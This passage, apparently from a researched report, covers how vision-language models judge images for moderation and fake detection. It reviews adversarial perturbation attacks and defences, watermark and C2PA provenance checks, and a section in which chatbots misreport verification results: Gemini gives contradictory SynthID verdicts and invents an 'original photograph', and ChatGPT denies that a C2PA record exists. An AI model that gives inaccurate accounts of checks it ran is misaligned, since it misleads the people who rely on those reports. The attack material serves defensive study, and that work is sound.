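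Meta's EU report gives a measure for its older systems, the share of automated removals on Facebook in the first half of 2025 that the company had reversed by the end of July. This is a selection from the 24 languages.

| Language | Automated removals later reversed |
|---|---|
| Slovenian | 5.9% |
| Romanian | 6.0% |
| Estonian | 6.4% |
| English | 10.7% |
| French | 15.7% |
| German | 18.5% |
| Spanish | 20.6% |
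| Italian | 23.1% |
| Maltese | 24.7% |

Meta reversed removals in Maltese about four times as often as in Slovenian. But small languages don't always have higher reversal rates. Slovenian and Estonian have among the lowest, while Spanish and Italian, which have plenty of text for a model to learn from, have some of the highest.

The rates don't reliably show which languages are moderated more accurately, because Meta can reverse a mistake only if it learns of it, often through a complaint. Suppose that 20% of automated removals are wrong in each of two languages, and that Meta reverses every wrong removal that a user complains about. If half of the affected users complain in one language and a tenth in the other, the published rates will be 10% and 2%. Moderation will look more accurate in the second language only because more of its users have given up on complaining or can't find the form.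 Meta calls the measure only an approximate indicator, since some restored posts did break the rules and some errors are never found.

The company's overall figure is 4.1%, lower than the figure for any single language. The overall and single-language figures aren't directly comparable, because the overall one also includes Instagram and may count items with no language attached. The 4.1% figure would give an Italian user a far too optimistic picture.

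The table also covers only official EU languages, so it leaves out the people most likely to have a problem, such as speakers of Amharic, Burmese and Tamil. The employees complained about errors outside English but gave no figures. More training text doesn't guarantee better results, as the *TextFake* scores for Amharic and English showed, so a platform has to test performance in each language on each task, with native speakers supplying the correct labels.

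### Witnesses whose pictures are called fake, and people misidentified

Base rates matter just as much when a newsroom asks a model which pictures are fake. Suppose the newsroom receives 1,000 photographs from witnesses and 50 of them are fake. The table applies the error rates from the August portrait study to these invented numbers.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught, out of 50 | 44 | 50 |
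| Real photographs called fake, out of 950 | 14 | 216 |
| "Fake" verdicts that are right | 76% | 19% |

An editor who discarded everything Claude Fable 5 labelled fake would lose 216 genuine photographs to stop 50 fakes. The numbers would be different for news pictures, which differ from portraits, but a model that never misses a fake can still harm witnesses more than one that misses a few if it rejects more genuine photographs.

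The evidence of harm consists mostly of individual cases. In one, many people dismissed a photograph of a hungry girl in Gaza as a lie because of Grok's answer. A professional photographer can dispute a verdict of "fake" with the original file and an agency's backing, but a bystander who filmed something on a phone may have neither, and may never learn that an editor rejected the footage because of a chatbot.

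The best measurements of misidentification come from laboratory attacks by Zhang and colleagues. They tested only famous faces, which models have seen many times, so their success rates may not apply to private people. Elon Musk could correct a chatbot's false report of his death in minutes, but someone with few followers couldn't do the same if a model wrongly linked them to a crime.

Moderation can also mistake genuine users for impostors. Meta says that AI cut user reports about impersonation of high-profile people by 80%, partly by looking at profile details and posting patterns instead of just matching names. Fewer reports suggest that fewer impostors got through, but they don't show how many genuine users lost their accounts because they share a celebrity's name or look like one, since those complaints would come from the users themselves rather than the celebrity.

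### Ordinary errors and deliberate perturbation

No published report of these bans, removals and wrong verdicts attributes the error to a perturbation. Most describe a system misjudging an unaltered post. Some involve other kinds of deliberate attack, such as the theft of Rodney's accounts. Constantin mentions that in May 2026 hackers used Meta's customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts, but that attack didn't target how a model interprets images.

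There seems to be no confirmed case of someone using a pixel perturbation against a platform's content review or to get a false verdict from a public chatbot. Meta lists "adversarial attacks" as one possible cause of a temporary rise in wrongful removals, but it gives no example, and the phrase could equally refer to a wave of spam.

Ordinary errors account for nearly all the documented harm, so an operator with a limited budget has good reason to measure those first. The lack of confirmed attacks is only weak evidence that attacks are rare, because a miss or false alarm caused by a perturbed picture looks like any other. Attackers also may not have needed perturbations, since they have easier methods, such as stealing an account or posting a fake that a chatbot will accept without any perturbation.

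To confirm that an image had been altered with a perturbation, an investigator would need the exact file the model judged and preferably the original picture. A screenshot or recompressed copy may have lost part of the change. In most of the suspension disputes that Appeals Centre Europe handles, the platform doesn't provide the content behind the ban, and sometimes says it can't find it. Without that content, nobody outside the platform could check those cases for tampering.

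## Making the model harder to mislead

Developers can train a VLM on altered images to restore much of the accuracy lost to an attack, and operators can restore some of it by asking the model the same question in several ways. Neither method stops every attack. Two 2026 studies tested these methods on captions and on questions about pictures, so the studies don't show how well either method would protect content review or checks of whether an image is real.

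### Training on misleading images

Adversarial training teaches a model to answer correctly even when someone has perturbed the image. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, give the standard formula, which in simplified notation is

min over θ of the average of { max over δ, with |δ| ≤ ε, of *L*( *f*θ( *x* + δ ), *y* ) }

Here *x* is a training image, *y* is its correct answer, δ is the perturbation and ε is the perturbation budget. The model is *f*θ, where θ is the set of internal numbers that training adjusts. The loss *L* measures how wrong an answer is. It is often the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, so it is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and 2.3 when it is 10%.

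The inner maximum in the formula describes an attacker looking for the most damaging perturbation within the budget. The outer minimum describes a developer adjusting the model to make that worst case as harmless as possible, on average over all the training images. In practice, a program calculates a damaging perturbation for each image in a small batch, adjusts the model to make the correct answers more likely, and repeats this with the next batch.

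Adversarial training usually makes the model worse at classifying untouched images. Nie and colleagues compared the original CLIP encoder with three versions trained against attacks that could change each pixel value by at most 4 steps out of 255. Across 16 image datasets, the original correctly classified 69.8% of untouched images and none of the attacked ones. The retrained versions correctly classified 49.6% to 56.3% of untouched images and 48.2% to 52.8% of attacked ones.

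Whether that is a good trade depends on how common attacks are. FARE, one of the retrained versions, lost 13.6 points on untouched images and gained 52.8 on attacked ones. If every mistake matters equally, FARE makes fewer mistakes overall only when attackers have altered more than about a fifth of the images:

13.6 / (13.6 + 52.8) ≈ 0.20

Few platforms can face attacks on that scale, although an operator might still accept the loss to protect someone whom attackers single out.

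Nie and colleagues found a way to reduce the loss. When they moved parts of a retrained encoder into the original one, most of the protection came from the earliest layers, while changes to the later layers mainly harmed accuracy on unfamiliar pictures. Their method therefore leaves the original encoder unchanged. It slightly blurs the image and mixes a fixed set of numbers, learned from 2,000 images, into the output of an early layer. It correctly classified 67.0% of untouched images and 57.2% of attacked ones.

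Part of the retrained encoder's protection comes from discarding fine detail. After retraining, its first layer suppressed high spatial frequencies, which carry much of an ordinary perturbation. Losing that detail does little harm when recognising a cat, but checking whether an image is real may depend on faint traces that an image generator left in the texture. Retraining could therefore make a model harder to attack but worse at spotting fakes, so developers should test both.

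### Why protection fades beyond the training budget

The inner search only covers changes up to ε, so the model isn't trained on larger ones. Training still gives some protection against them, but it weakens as the perturbation grows. Nie and colleagues tested this by adding their method to LLaVA, an open VLM, and attacking it with changes of up to 16 steps. The table shows how often the model still identified the original object.

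| Budget used in training | Captions | Answers to questions |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 21.3% | 22.6% |
| 4 steps | 38.7% | 36.3% |
| 8 steps | 64.3% | 61.9% |
| 16 steps | 85.3% | 79.4% |

Training with the largest budget lowered accuracy on untouched images by less than two percentage points. However, the undefended model answered every question correctly before the attack, so the test was too easy to show whether accuracy would fall further on harder tasks.

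Defences that don't change the model's weights also weaken as the attack's budget grows. *TAME* (2026) describes one that adjusts the model's prompt separately for each image. With this defence, the model's accuracy under attack was 53.1% at a budget of 1 step, 45.1% at 2 and 28.8% at 4. Zhang and colleagues mostly used 8 steps against commercial chatbots, and 32 for medicine boxes, so a good result at 1 or 2 steps is weak evidence that a defence would withstand attacks like theirs.

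### Building a VLM around a sturdier encoder

Most developers who harden a VLM retrain only its image encoder and keep the encoder's output close to the original, so that the rest of the model still works with it. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) argue in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* that this restriction limits the protection. They started with an encoder that other researchers had trained on perturbed images and captions from the web, and trained LLaVA's projector and language model to work with it. In another version, they also used perturbed images, with a budget of 4 steps, to train those two parts.

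The attacker in their tests had white-box access. The table gives average accuracy on four collections of questions about pictures.

| Version of LLaVA | Untouched | 4 steps | 8 steps | 8 steps, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP encoder | 54.6% | 14.0% | 12.5% | 0% |
| FARE encoder | 48.5% | 30.9% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| Sturdier encoder | 51.9% | 43.0% | 32.5% | 25.9% |
| Sturdier encoder and further adversarial training | 49.4% | 43.0% | 34.0% | 30.2% |

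Under the strongest attack, the last version kept well over half of its accuracy, while the ordinary one lost all of it. The last version still got many questions wrong that it had answered correctly before the attack. The results were similar for captions, which were scored by comparing their wording with captions written by people. Under the strongest attack, the last version's score fell from 92.1 to 43.5, and the ordinary version's fell from 100.3 to 1.1.

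One of the four collections, VizWiz, consists of questions from blind people. On these, the last version scored 41.1% without an attack and 28.2% under the strongest one, compared with 43.6% and 0% for the ordinary model. On untouched images, it fell further behind the ordinary model on questions that require reading text in a picture, scoring 36.3% compared with 42.9%. Someone who uses the model to read labels aloud would notice that lower accuracy every day, even though they might never be targeted by an attack.

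Adding adversarial training only at the end doesn't give the same benefit. When Malik and colleagues applied their final stage of adversarial training to LLaVA with its ordinary encoder, accuracy on untouched images fell from 54.6% to 36.6%, and the strongest attack still reduced accuracy to zero. Better methods for retraining an existing encoder have brought smaller gains. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports an average improvement of 1.4 points over FARE on questions attacked with a budget of 8 steps.

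Malik and colleagues also tested whether their models mentioned objects that weren't in the picture, and whether a perturbed image could make them write toxic text. They didn't test judgments about whether an image is real, or the labelling of harmful images.

### Asking the question several ways

An operator who rents a model from another company can't retrain its encoder, but can change the questions the model is asked. *PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026), short for paraphrase, decomposition and aggregation, uses this to defend a model without access to its internals. A language model that never receives the image rewrites the user's question in five ways and splits each version into three simpler questions. The VLM answers all 15. The language model then combines each group of three answers into one, and a majority vote among the five results determines the final answer.

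In one example, an attack made the model say that jeans were the main object in a picture of a T-shirt. After the model answered separate questions about the type of garment and the part of the body it covers, the vote selected the T-shirt. The method relies on the perturbation being less effective against questions the attacker didn't plan for.

Xu and colleagues tested PDA on questions about photographs and on naming objects in generated pictures. The table shows LLaVA's accuracy with PDA and with simpler defences after a white-box attack with a budget of 2 steps.

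| Defence | Questions | Naming objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 25% |
| Vote among several answers to the same question | 49% | 32% |
| Reasoning before answering | 51% | 53% |
| JPEG compression | 68% | 51% |
| Random changes to the image | 70% | 55% |
| PDA | 75% | 57% |
| PDA and random changes to the image | 80% | 67% |

PDA barely affected accuracy on untouched photographs, but it raised accuracy on untouched generated pictures from 62.5% to 75.8%, so some of its gain under attack may come from better answers in general. PDA also helped commercial models on pictures perturbed to mislead LLaVA. It raised GPT-5's accuracy at naming objects from 67% to 76%, and Claude and Gemini improved too. Without those models' scores on the untouched pictures, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from resisting the attack.

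Processing an image took 15.5 seconds with the full method and 4.5 seconds without it. A simplified version took 5.5 seconds and sometimes did just as well. Even a small delay adds up on a platform that reviews millions of images a day, though an operator could use the full method only for difficult cases.

Xu and colleagues also tested captions, where the gain was small. They did not test content moderation or checks on whether an image is real. A moderation rule may be easy to split into questions such as "Is there a weapon?" and "Is anyone injured?" It is less clear how to split "Is this a real photograph?", because a generated picture can show ordinary objects in sensible places.

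### Processing the image first

Compression, resizing and blurring can remove fine patterns that an attacker has added to an image before it reaches the model. JPEG compression worked well in Xu and colleagues' test but only slightly weakened Shi and colleagues' attack on Llama Guard 3 Vision, so its effect depends on the attack. An attacker who expects compression can also account for it when calculating changes to the image, and keep only those that survive it.

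Adding random noise can also help. Malik and colleagues found that an attacker's perturbation often moves the numbers the encoder produces for an image into an unstable region, and that noise pushes them back towards those of the original image. Adding noise raised the ordinary LLaVA's accuracy under attack from near zero to about that of the hardened models. The defence still worked against an attacker who planned for noise, but not against one who knew the defence fully.

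All these steps can also destroy evidence, such as small print or the traces left by an image generator. An operator could run the model on both the original and a processed copy and have a person review the image when the answers differ, but matching answers could still be wrong.

### Comparing several models

A second model helps most if its image encoder has different weaknesses. When Malik and colleagues made perturbations against LLaVA with its ordinary encoder and tried them on a version with the FARE encoder, the FARE version's caption score fell only from 117.9 to 114.1. Perturbations made against the FARE version cut the ordinary version's score from 126.5 to 44.9. Both tests used a budget of 8 steps. An attacker can also design one perturbation against several encoders at once, as Zhang and colleagues did to mislead commercial chatbots.

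A VLM that combines two image encoders can be easier to mislead than one that uses only the more robust encoder. Under an attack with a budget of 8 steps, a model with a hardened encoder had a caption score of 75.6, one with the ordinary CLIP encoder scored 8.4, and one with both scored 10.9. The attacker needed to disrupt only the CLIP encoder, because the language model relied on it too.

A platform that uses separate models has to decide what to do when they disagree. If it blocks an image only when both models flag it, an attacker can get a harmful image through by fooling either one. If it blocks an image when either model flags it, an attacker can get a harmless image blocked by fooling just one. Sending disagreements to a person avoids both problems but gives reviewers more work.

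A purpose-built deepfake detector, used as a second check, may be no harder to mislead than a vision-language model. Some detectors that work by reconstructing the image have no trained classifier for an attacker to target, but *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) shows that perturbations can mislead them too. The paper attributes this weakness to the reconstruction-based approach itself.

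### Guarantees that cover very small changes

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the answer. The best-known method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image, has the model classify each one and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins with probability *p*, and σ is the typical size of the noise, then a simple version of the guarantee covers every perturbation whose total size is below

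*R* = σ × *z*(*p*)

where *z* is the bell-curve function used earlier for portrait verdicts. Total size here means the square root of the sum of all the squared changes.

If the noise is typically 128 steps, enough to make a photograph very grainy, and the model gives the same answer 99% of the time, then *R* is 128 × 2.33, or about 298. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, changing every number by 8 steps produces a perturbation with a total size of 8 × 388, or about 3,100. The guarantee would cover a uniform change of only about 0.8 steps. Operators would also have to run the model many times per image and estimate *p* cautiously from those runs.

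A certified defence comes with a proof that small changes to an image won't change the model's answer. The proof doesn't show that the original answer was correct, and it doesn't cover larger changes that people may overlook. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes a "Shadow Attack" that broke certified defences.

### Describing the image and declining to answer

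Asking the model to describe an image before judging it may expose an attack, but only if someone compares the description with the picture. A blind user usually can't do this, and no one does it when a platform approves images automatically.

Reasoning doesn't reliably correct a model's verdict either. In Xu and colleagues' test, reasoning helped much more with naming objects than with answering questions. Lee and colleagues found that it usually made models more likely to follow misleading text in an image.

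A model could also decline to judge images that seem to contain a perturbation. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes a detector that compares each image with a varied set of prompts and looks for an unusual pattern of responses, including responses that shift when the image changes slightly. The detector worked well on attacks like those it was trained on and kept much of its accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

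If attacks are rare, most of an attack detector's alarms may be false, just as most of a guard model's flags can be wrong when harmful images are rare. Declining to answer can also help an attacker who wants to cast doubt on a genuine news photograph, since the reply "I can't verify this" may be enough to create that doubt. Declining works best when there is another way to check the image, such as a human reviewer or a signed record of its origin.

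### Attacks designed around the defence

Someone designs an adaptive attack after learning how a defence works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says that anyone proposing a defence must try to attack it this way. Many attacks rely on gradients, which show how the model's error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. A defence can make gradients useless without removing the mistakes they would have helped an attacker find. Standard attacks then fail, and the defence looks strong until someone finds those mistakes another way.

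Researchers can miss a defence's weaknesses even when they look for them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated 13 defences from leading conferences, although the defences' developers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. No single strategy worked on all 13, and they concluded that testers have to tailor the attack to each defence and can't rely on an automatic tool to do it.

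The recent results depend heavily on the choice of attack. Nie and colleagues' model scored 57.2% against a well-known set of automated attacks. Under PGD, an older and simpler method, it scored 53.5% with the same budget, slightly below FARE's 53.7%. The same change of attack lowered the score of a version of their defence that needs no training from 48.4% to 39.2%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends trying many attacks and counting an image as protected only if it survives them all. By that standard, the two versions can't score above 53.5% and 39.2%.

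Xu and colleagues tested PDA against adaptive attacks, using perturbations designed to work across many paraphrases and ways of splitting the question. Accuracy on questions fell only from 75% to 70% at worst. But an attack that accounted for both paraphrasing and splitting did less damage than attacks that accounted for only one, which suggests that the search wasn't finding the worst perturbations. Their ordinary attack may have been weak as well. With a budget of 8 steps, undefended LLaVA still answered 39% of questions correctly, while Malik and colleagues' strongest attack reduced a very similar model's accuracy to zero on the same collection. A buyer can check how much damage an attack does to the undefended model, because surviving a weak attack is little evidence that a defense works.

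### The sceptical view and repeated attempts

Zhang and colleagues expect VLMs to remain vulnerable in the near future. They point out that basic attacks from ten years ago still work, and that researchers keep breaking new defences soon after they appear. They accept that adversarial training gives real protection, but say it scales poorly to large models, doesn't carry over to other kinds of attack and lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

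Malik and colleagues' results weaken the last objection, since their more robust encoder lowered LLaVA's score on unaltered questions by less than three points. But the wider argument still stands, because the same model lost half its accuracy under the strongest attack. The two groups also had different goals. A developer can reasonably count a lower attack success rate as progress, but an attacker who wants one viral post needs to succeed only once.

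Zhang and colleagues make this point with a defence that stops 95% of attempts. If each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

The table shows how the chance grows for better defences.

| Share of attempts stopped | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 64% | 99% |
| 99% | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 2% | 10% |

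Real attempts aren't independent. Twenty similar versions of one picture may all fail for the same reason, which would make the true chance lower than 64%. But an attacker who learns from each failure could succeed more often than the table shows.

A platform can limit how often an account may submit similar images, which reduces the number of attempts but not the chance that each one succeeds. With three attempts against the 95% defence, the attacker's chance falls to 14%, but using seven accounts with three attempts each raises it to 66%. Limits therefore work better if the platform also links related accounts and recognises near-identical images. They matter most when a guard model is private and the attacker can learn only from the platform's decisions.

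Limits on repeated attempts are much less effective against someone who can practise elsewhere, whether through a developer API, from a private social media account or with a downloadable model. They also can't stop an attack that causes false alarms, because the people uploading the altered picture are strangers who may each try only once. A platform that treats every repeated attempt as an attack will also punish some innocent users, because someone whose holiday photo it wrongly blocked may upload it again.

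## Checking where an image came from

Even a hardened VLM judges a picture by its appearance. A provenance check instead looks for evidence of where the image came from, in the form of a signed record or a hidden mark left in the file by a camera or an AI tool. The two methods can give very different results. One detector rated pictures of Donald Trump on a golf course "93% real", but they carried a watermark from OpenAI's tools that a program designed to look for it could detect, however realistic the pictures looked.

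### Signed records

C2PA is a technical standard for attaching a signed history to a file. The name stands for the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which had more than 6,000 members and affiliates in early 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID*. Companies usually call the records Content Credentials. The process has four steps:

1. A camera, an editing program or an AI tool writes a record that can include what made the image, when, and with which edits.
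2. It calculates a hash, a short code that changes completely if even one pixel changes, and puts this in the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret key. A certificate states whose key it is.
4. Anyone who receives the file can run a checking program, which recalculates the hash and tests the signature.

If the hash and signature both match, nobody has altered the picture since it was signed. That rules out any perturbation added later, because changing a single pixel value by one step would break the match.

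Records can help show that a photograph is real, as well as that an image was generated. Google's Pixel 10 phones attach one to every photograph taken with the built-in camera app, 9to5Google reports. Meta plans to label such photographs on Instagram as coming from a camera, according to Windows Report's *Google Expands AI Verification Tools Across Gemini, Search, Chrome, and Pixel*. But a camera signs whatever it photographs, so a photograph of a fake image on a screen also gets a valid record.

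The record's main weakness is that it is stored as metadata, which is easy to lose. For *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*, The Decoder downloaded a video from OpenAI's generator Sora with the site's download button and found the record intact, but a copy of the same video saved through the browser had no record. TechYes quotes OpenAI as saying that most social media platforms remove metadata from uploads and that taking a screenshot can also remove it.

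### Invisible watermarks

SynthID, from Google DeepMind, puts the evidence in the pixels instead. The AI company's software makes faint changes across the image, and a trained detector later looks for them. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the version for pictures and reports that it withstands common changes to an image better than competing methods.

A watermark relies on the same arithmetic as a perturbation, in which many tiny changes add up. In a simplified scheme, the software raises half of an image's numbers by 1 step and lowers the other half by 1, following a secret pattern. The detector adds the numbers in the raised positions and subtracts those in the lowered ones. In an unmarked image the total is close to zero, typically within *σ*√*n*, where *n* is how many numbers the image holds and *σ* is how much they vary. The watermark increases the total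 by *n*, so its strength in standard deviations is

*z* = *n* / (*σ*√*n*) = √*n* / *σ*

With *σ* at 40, a 224-by-224-pixel image has a *z* of 9.7. Suppose the detector reports a watermark only when the total is more than 4 standard deviations above zero, which happens by chance in about one in 32,000 unmarked images. It will find the watermark in practically every full image, about 80% of crops that keep a quarter of the picture, and only 6% of crops that keep a sixteenth. SynthID uses trained networks instead of this simple sum, but with any watermark, a smaller piece of the image gives the detector less evidence.

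In July, Reuters found that Meta's checker for its own watermark missed cropped pictures from Meta's own image generator. Meta replied that heavy cropping may remove the signal, according to EBU Spotlight. The same month, a fake picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread on Reddit and X. The fact-checking site Snopes detected Google's SynthID watermark in the picture even though people had been sharing it as screenshots, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*.

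| What happens to the image | Signed record | Invisible watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping in software that supports C2PA | The software can add the crop to the history | Usually survives a light crop |
| Cropping in other software | Lost, or no longer matches | Usually survives a light crop |
| Compression by a platform | Usually lost | Usually survives |
| Screenshot | Lost | Often survives |

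The two methods can also work together. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announces that the company uses both. heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling* explains that if an image has lost its record but kept its watermark, an identifier in the watermark might allow the record to be restored.

### SynthID.com and what its answers mean

Until October 2026, Google's standalone detector was open only to journalists, researchers and other media professionals. On 7 October, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced a public version at SynthID.com. It is free but requires signing in with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account. It checks images, video and audio from the AI tools of Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, and Google said that Apple would follow "soon". *Google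 opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026) gives Google's count of more than 180 billion images and videos watermarked since 2023.

That still leaves out many image generators. For *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, Novak (2026) uploaded a picture made with Grok. The site reported that it had found no SynthID watermark and that a partner's AI was unlikely to have made the picture. The result included a caveat that the picture might have come from another company's tool, or from a partner's tool before that partner adopted the watermark. OpenAI adopted it only in May 2026, so the caveat applies to a great many older ChatGPT pictures. Constantin notes that people can also strip watermarks in some cases.

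| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Valid record from a camera | This device captured the picture and nobody has changed it since | Whether someone staged the scene or wrote a false caption |
| Valid record from an AI tool | The tool made or edited the image | Whether the image is misleading |
| No record | Very little, since many cameras add none and many websites remove them | Almost everything |
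| SynthID detected | A participating company's AI made or edited the image | How much the AI changed |
| SynthID not detected | Recent, intact output from a participating company is unlikely | Other generators, older images and lost watermarks |

Suppose again that a newsroom receives 1,000 photographs from witnesses, of which 50 are fake. If 40% of the fakes come from participating companies and the detector finds 95% of their watermarks, it catches 19. Suppose also that 4% of the 950 real photographs carry a watermark because someone retouched them with Google's AI. That adds 38 detections. These percentages are invented, but they show how differently the two results behave:

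share of unflagged pictures that are fake = 31 / 943 ≈ 3.3%

share of flagged pictures that are real but edited = 38 / 57 ≈ 67%

The absence of a watermark lowers the chance that a picture is fake only from 5% to 3.3%. A detected watermark is very strong evidence that AI was used to make or edit the picture, but two-thirds of the flagged pictures show something that really happened.

### Five politicians' pictures

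On 21 October, two weeks after the launch, Full Fact (2026) published an investigation into Google's detector. The tool had reported that five images shared by politicians were "made or edited" with AI, but the people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the detector after the investigation, so earlier results are worth rechecking.

Such a result has two obvious explanations: the detector may have found a watermark that isn't there, or an AI tool may have altered the picture without the poster knowing. For example, an assistant may have tidied up a photograph with a phone app before giving it to the politician who posted it. A sincere denial therefore doesn't prove that the detector was wrong. Five cases alone also can't show how often it flags untouched photographs.

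In an earlier complaint, made in February, the journalist Berg (2026) told Google that SynthID had flagged genuine professional photographs after they were edited in Adobe's Lightroom from RAW files, the unprocessed data from a camera's sensor. This is one person's report, and no independent test has confirmed it. A photographer who still has the RAW file could investigate by saving a copy after each edit and checking each one. If the flag appears after a step that used no AI, the detector has made an error.

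Even rare false positives matter because people trust a positive result so much. Google's checks in Search, Chrome and the Gemini app handle over a million requests a day. If none of those files carried a watermark and the detector wrongly flagged one in 100,000, there would be about ten false positives a day, and each could lead to someone being accused of posting an AI image.

### Edited photographs and generated images

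Google told Full Fact that a watermark can't show whether AI made a whole picture or modified an existing one, according to Full Fact's *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI*. A platform that labels every image with a detected watermark "AI-generated" will therefore mislabel some real photographs that were edited with AI.

A picture shared by John Swinney, the leader of the Scottish National Party, shows why it can be hard to label an image as real or generated. It came from a press event in Edinburgh, but the writing on the signs was garbled. Full Fact's *SNP edited image sows confusion online* describes news agencies' photographs of almost the same scene, with clear writing and a darker billboard. The party said that it had edited the picture quickly because sunlight obscured the billboard, and that the people were "100% real", but it didn't directly say whether it had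 used AI. Calling the picture generated would wrongly suggest that the event never took place, but leaving it unlabelled would suggest that the signs really looked like that.

A small edit can also change the meaning of a picture completely. Full Fact's *Fake AI-edited image of Reform UK MP Sarah Pochin circulates online* mentions two real campaign photographs of another Reform MP, Lee Anderson, in which someone had changed the ethnicity of supporters and, in one case, rewritten a sign to insult the party's voters. Most of each picture presumably remained authentic. The share of pixels that AI changed is therefore a poor basis for a label, and a platform would do better to ask whether the edit changed what the picture says about the event. Three labels would cover most cases:

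- "AI-generated image", when the scene as a whole never happened.
- "Altered photograph", with a few words on what changed, when an edit affects what the picture appears to show.
- "Photograph, retouched with AI", when the edit affects only things like brightness.

If the platform has only a detected watermark, it can't choose between these three, and the accurate label is "made or edited with AI, extent unknown". To choose one, it needs a C2PA history that lists the edits, or the original photograph for comparison. Comparing the image with the original also helps if somebody tries to discredit a genuine photograph by making a trivial AI edit and circulating the watermarked copy.

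### When a chatbot reports the result

Many people will check a watermark by asking a chatbot, which brings back the guesswork that provenance was meant to avoid. Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* says that Gemini checks for the SynthID watermark and also uses "its own reasoning" in the reply. The user gets one block of text, in which a detector result and a guess based on the picture's appearance can sound the same.

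In January 2026, the White House posted a photograph of the arrest of an activist, Nekima Levy Armstrong, altered so that she seemed to be crying. An official had already posted a version in which she looked composed. The reporters behind The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026) asked Gemini to check the White House picture for SynthID and got three different answers in the space of a few hours:

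| Attempt | Gemini's answer | Did it mention SynthID? |
|---|---|---|
| First | Google's AI had probably generated or modified the picture | Yes |
| Second | The picture was an authentic photograph, and she looked "stoic" | No |
| Third | Google's AI had not made the picture | Yes |

The Intercept had already published a story based on the first answer. Google said it couldn't reproduce that answer and didn't explain the discrepancy. The second answer looks like a visual guess, apparently about the wrong picture, since "stoic" fits the unaltered version. The first and third answers both cited SynthID but contradicted each other, so a chatbot that cites the tool may not have reported its result correctly.

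Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, later found a specific fault of this kind. He uploaded a real picture and a generated one to the same Gemini chat, asked about the watermark each time, and repeated the test with videos and in both orders. In all four chats, Gemini gave the second file the first file's result. Gemini had briefly displayed a graphic indicating that it was contacting a verification tool, so even a user who watched for signs of a real check would have been misled. Google told Schenk on 16 July that it had fixed the fault.

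Other failures can happen even when the connection works. The Decoder's reporter gave ChatGPT a video that carried a C2PA record, and it replied confidently that there wasn't one. Novak showed Gemini a generated picture of Trump, the Texas politician Ken Paxton and the McDonald's mascot Grimace on a golf course. Gemini correctly answered that AI had generated or edited the image, but then described an "original photograph" without Grimace, giving a date and the name of the golf club. Novak could find no such photograph. The correct first answer could lead a reader to trust the description that followed.

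Developers could fix much of this by showing the detector's own result in a box separate from the model's comments, with the file name and the time of the check. Screen readers should be able to read the box, because a blind user may miss a graphic that appears briefly. Until chatbots do this, a user who needs a dependable answer should use the standalone checker.

### In what order to check a picture

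A reviewer with one doubtful picture should check its provenance first, then run a reverse image search, then contact the source, and ask a VLM last.

The reviewer should check provenance first because it takes seconds and doesn't depend on how convincing the picture looks. They should use the earliest file available, since a screenshot will have lost any signed record. They should also use more than one checker, because different checkers look for different marks. SynthID.com doesn't look for Meta's watermark, for instance, while OpenAI's page reads both SynthID and C2PA. A platform can automate this step and should run it before its upload software compresses the image. OpenAI has offered developers access to its checks since July, and Google was testing a similar service with companies including Snap and Canva in May, according to InfoQ's *Google Expands SynthID Adoption for AI Watermarking,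 Previews Content Detection API* (2026). If a check finds nothing, or finds only that AI "made or edited" the picture, the reviewer needs to continue with other checks.

**Reverse image search** is nearly as quick, and it can catch an old picture with a new caption, which a provenance check often can't. One image supposedly showed the crowd at a London march on 16 May. Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite the Kingdom march* found copies from February, which was enough to disprove the caption whether or not AI had made the picture. It also found a SynthID watermark. A search may also turn up an earlier or larger copy, which should go back through the provenance check. Reviewers need to open the matching pages and check their dates. Full Fact's *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) found that the AI summaries above Google's image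 search results failed to recognise false claims about at least ten misleading clips.

**Contacting the source** takes longer, but it may be the only check that works for a picture too new to turn up in a search. The reviewer can ask for the original file and the frames taken before and after it, ask where the photographer was standing, and compare the answers with other people's pictures of the same event. The original file is better evidence than the source's word, because the source may lie or may not know what an app did to the picture. The reviewer shouldn't consider a witness less credible because they can't safely reply.

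**A VLM's assessment** comes last because it is the weakest evidence of the four. Its accuracy varies widely with the kind of picture, and a slight change to the image can reverse the model's answer without making it sound less confident. A reviewer who first reads "this is authentic" may also check the image less carefully. The model is more useful for suggesting things to check, such as the words on a shop sign or the name of a building in the background, because a person can then confirm them on a map. If the model's answer contradicts an original file from the photographer, the reviewer should trust the file.

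## Arranging human review, appeals and legal responsibility

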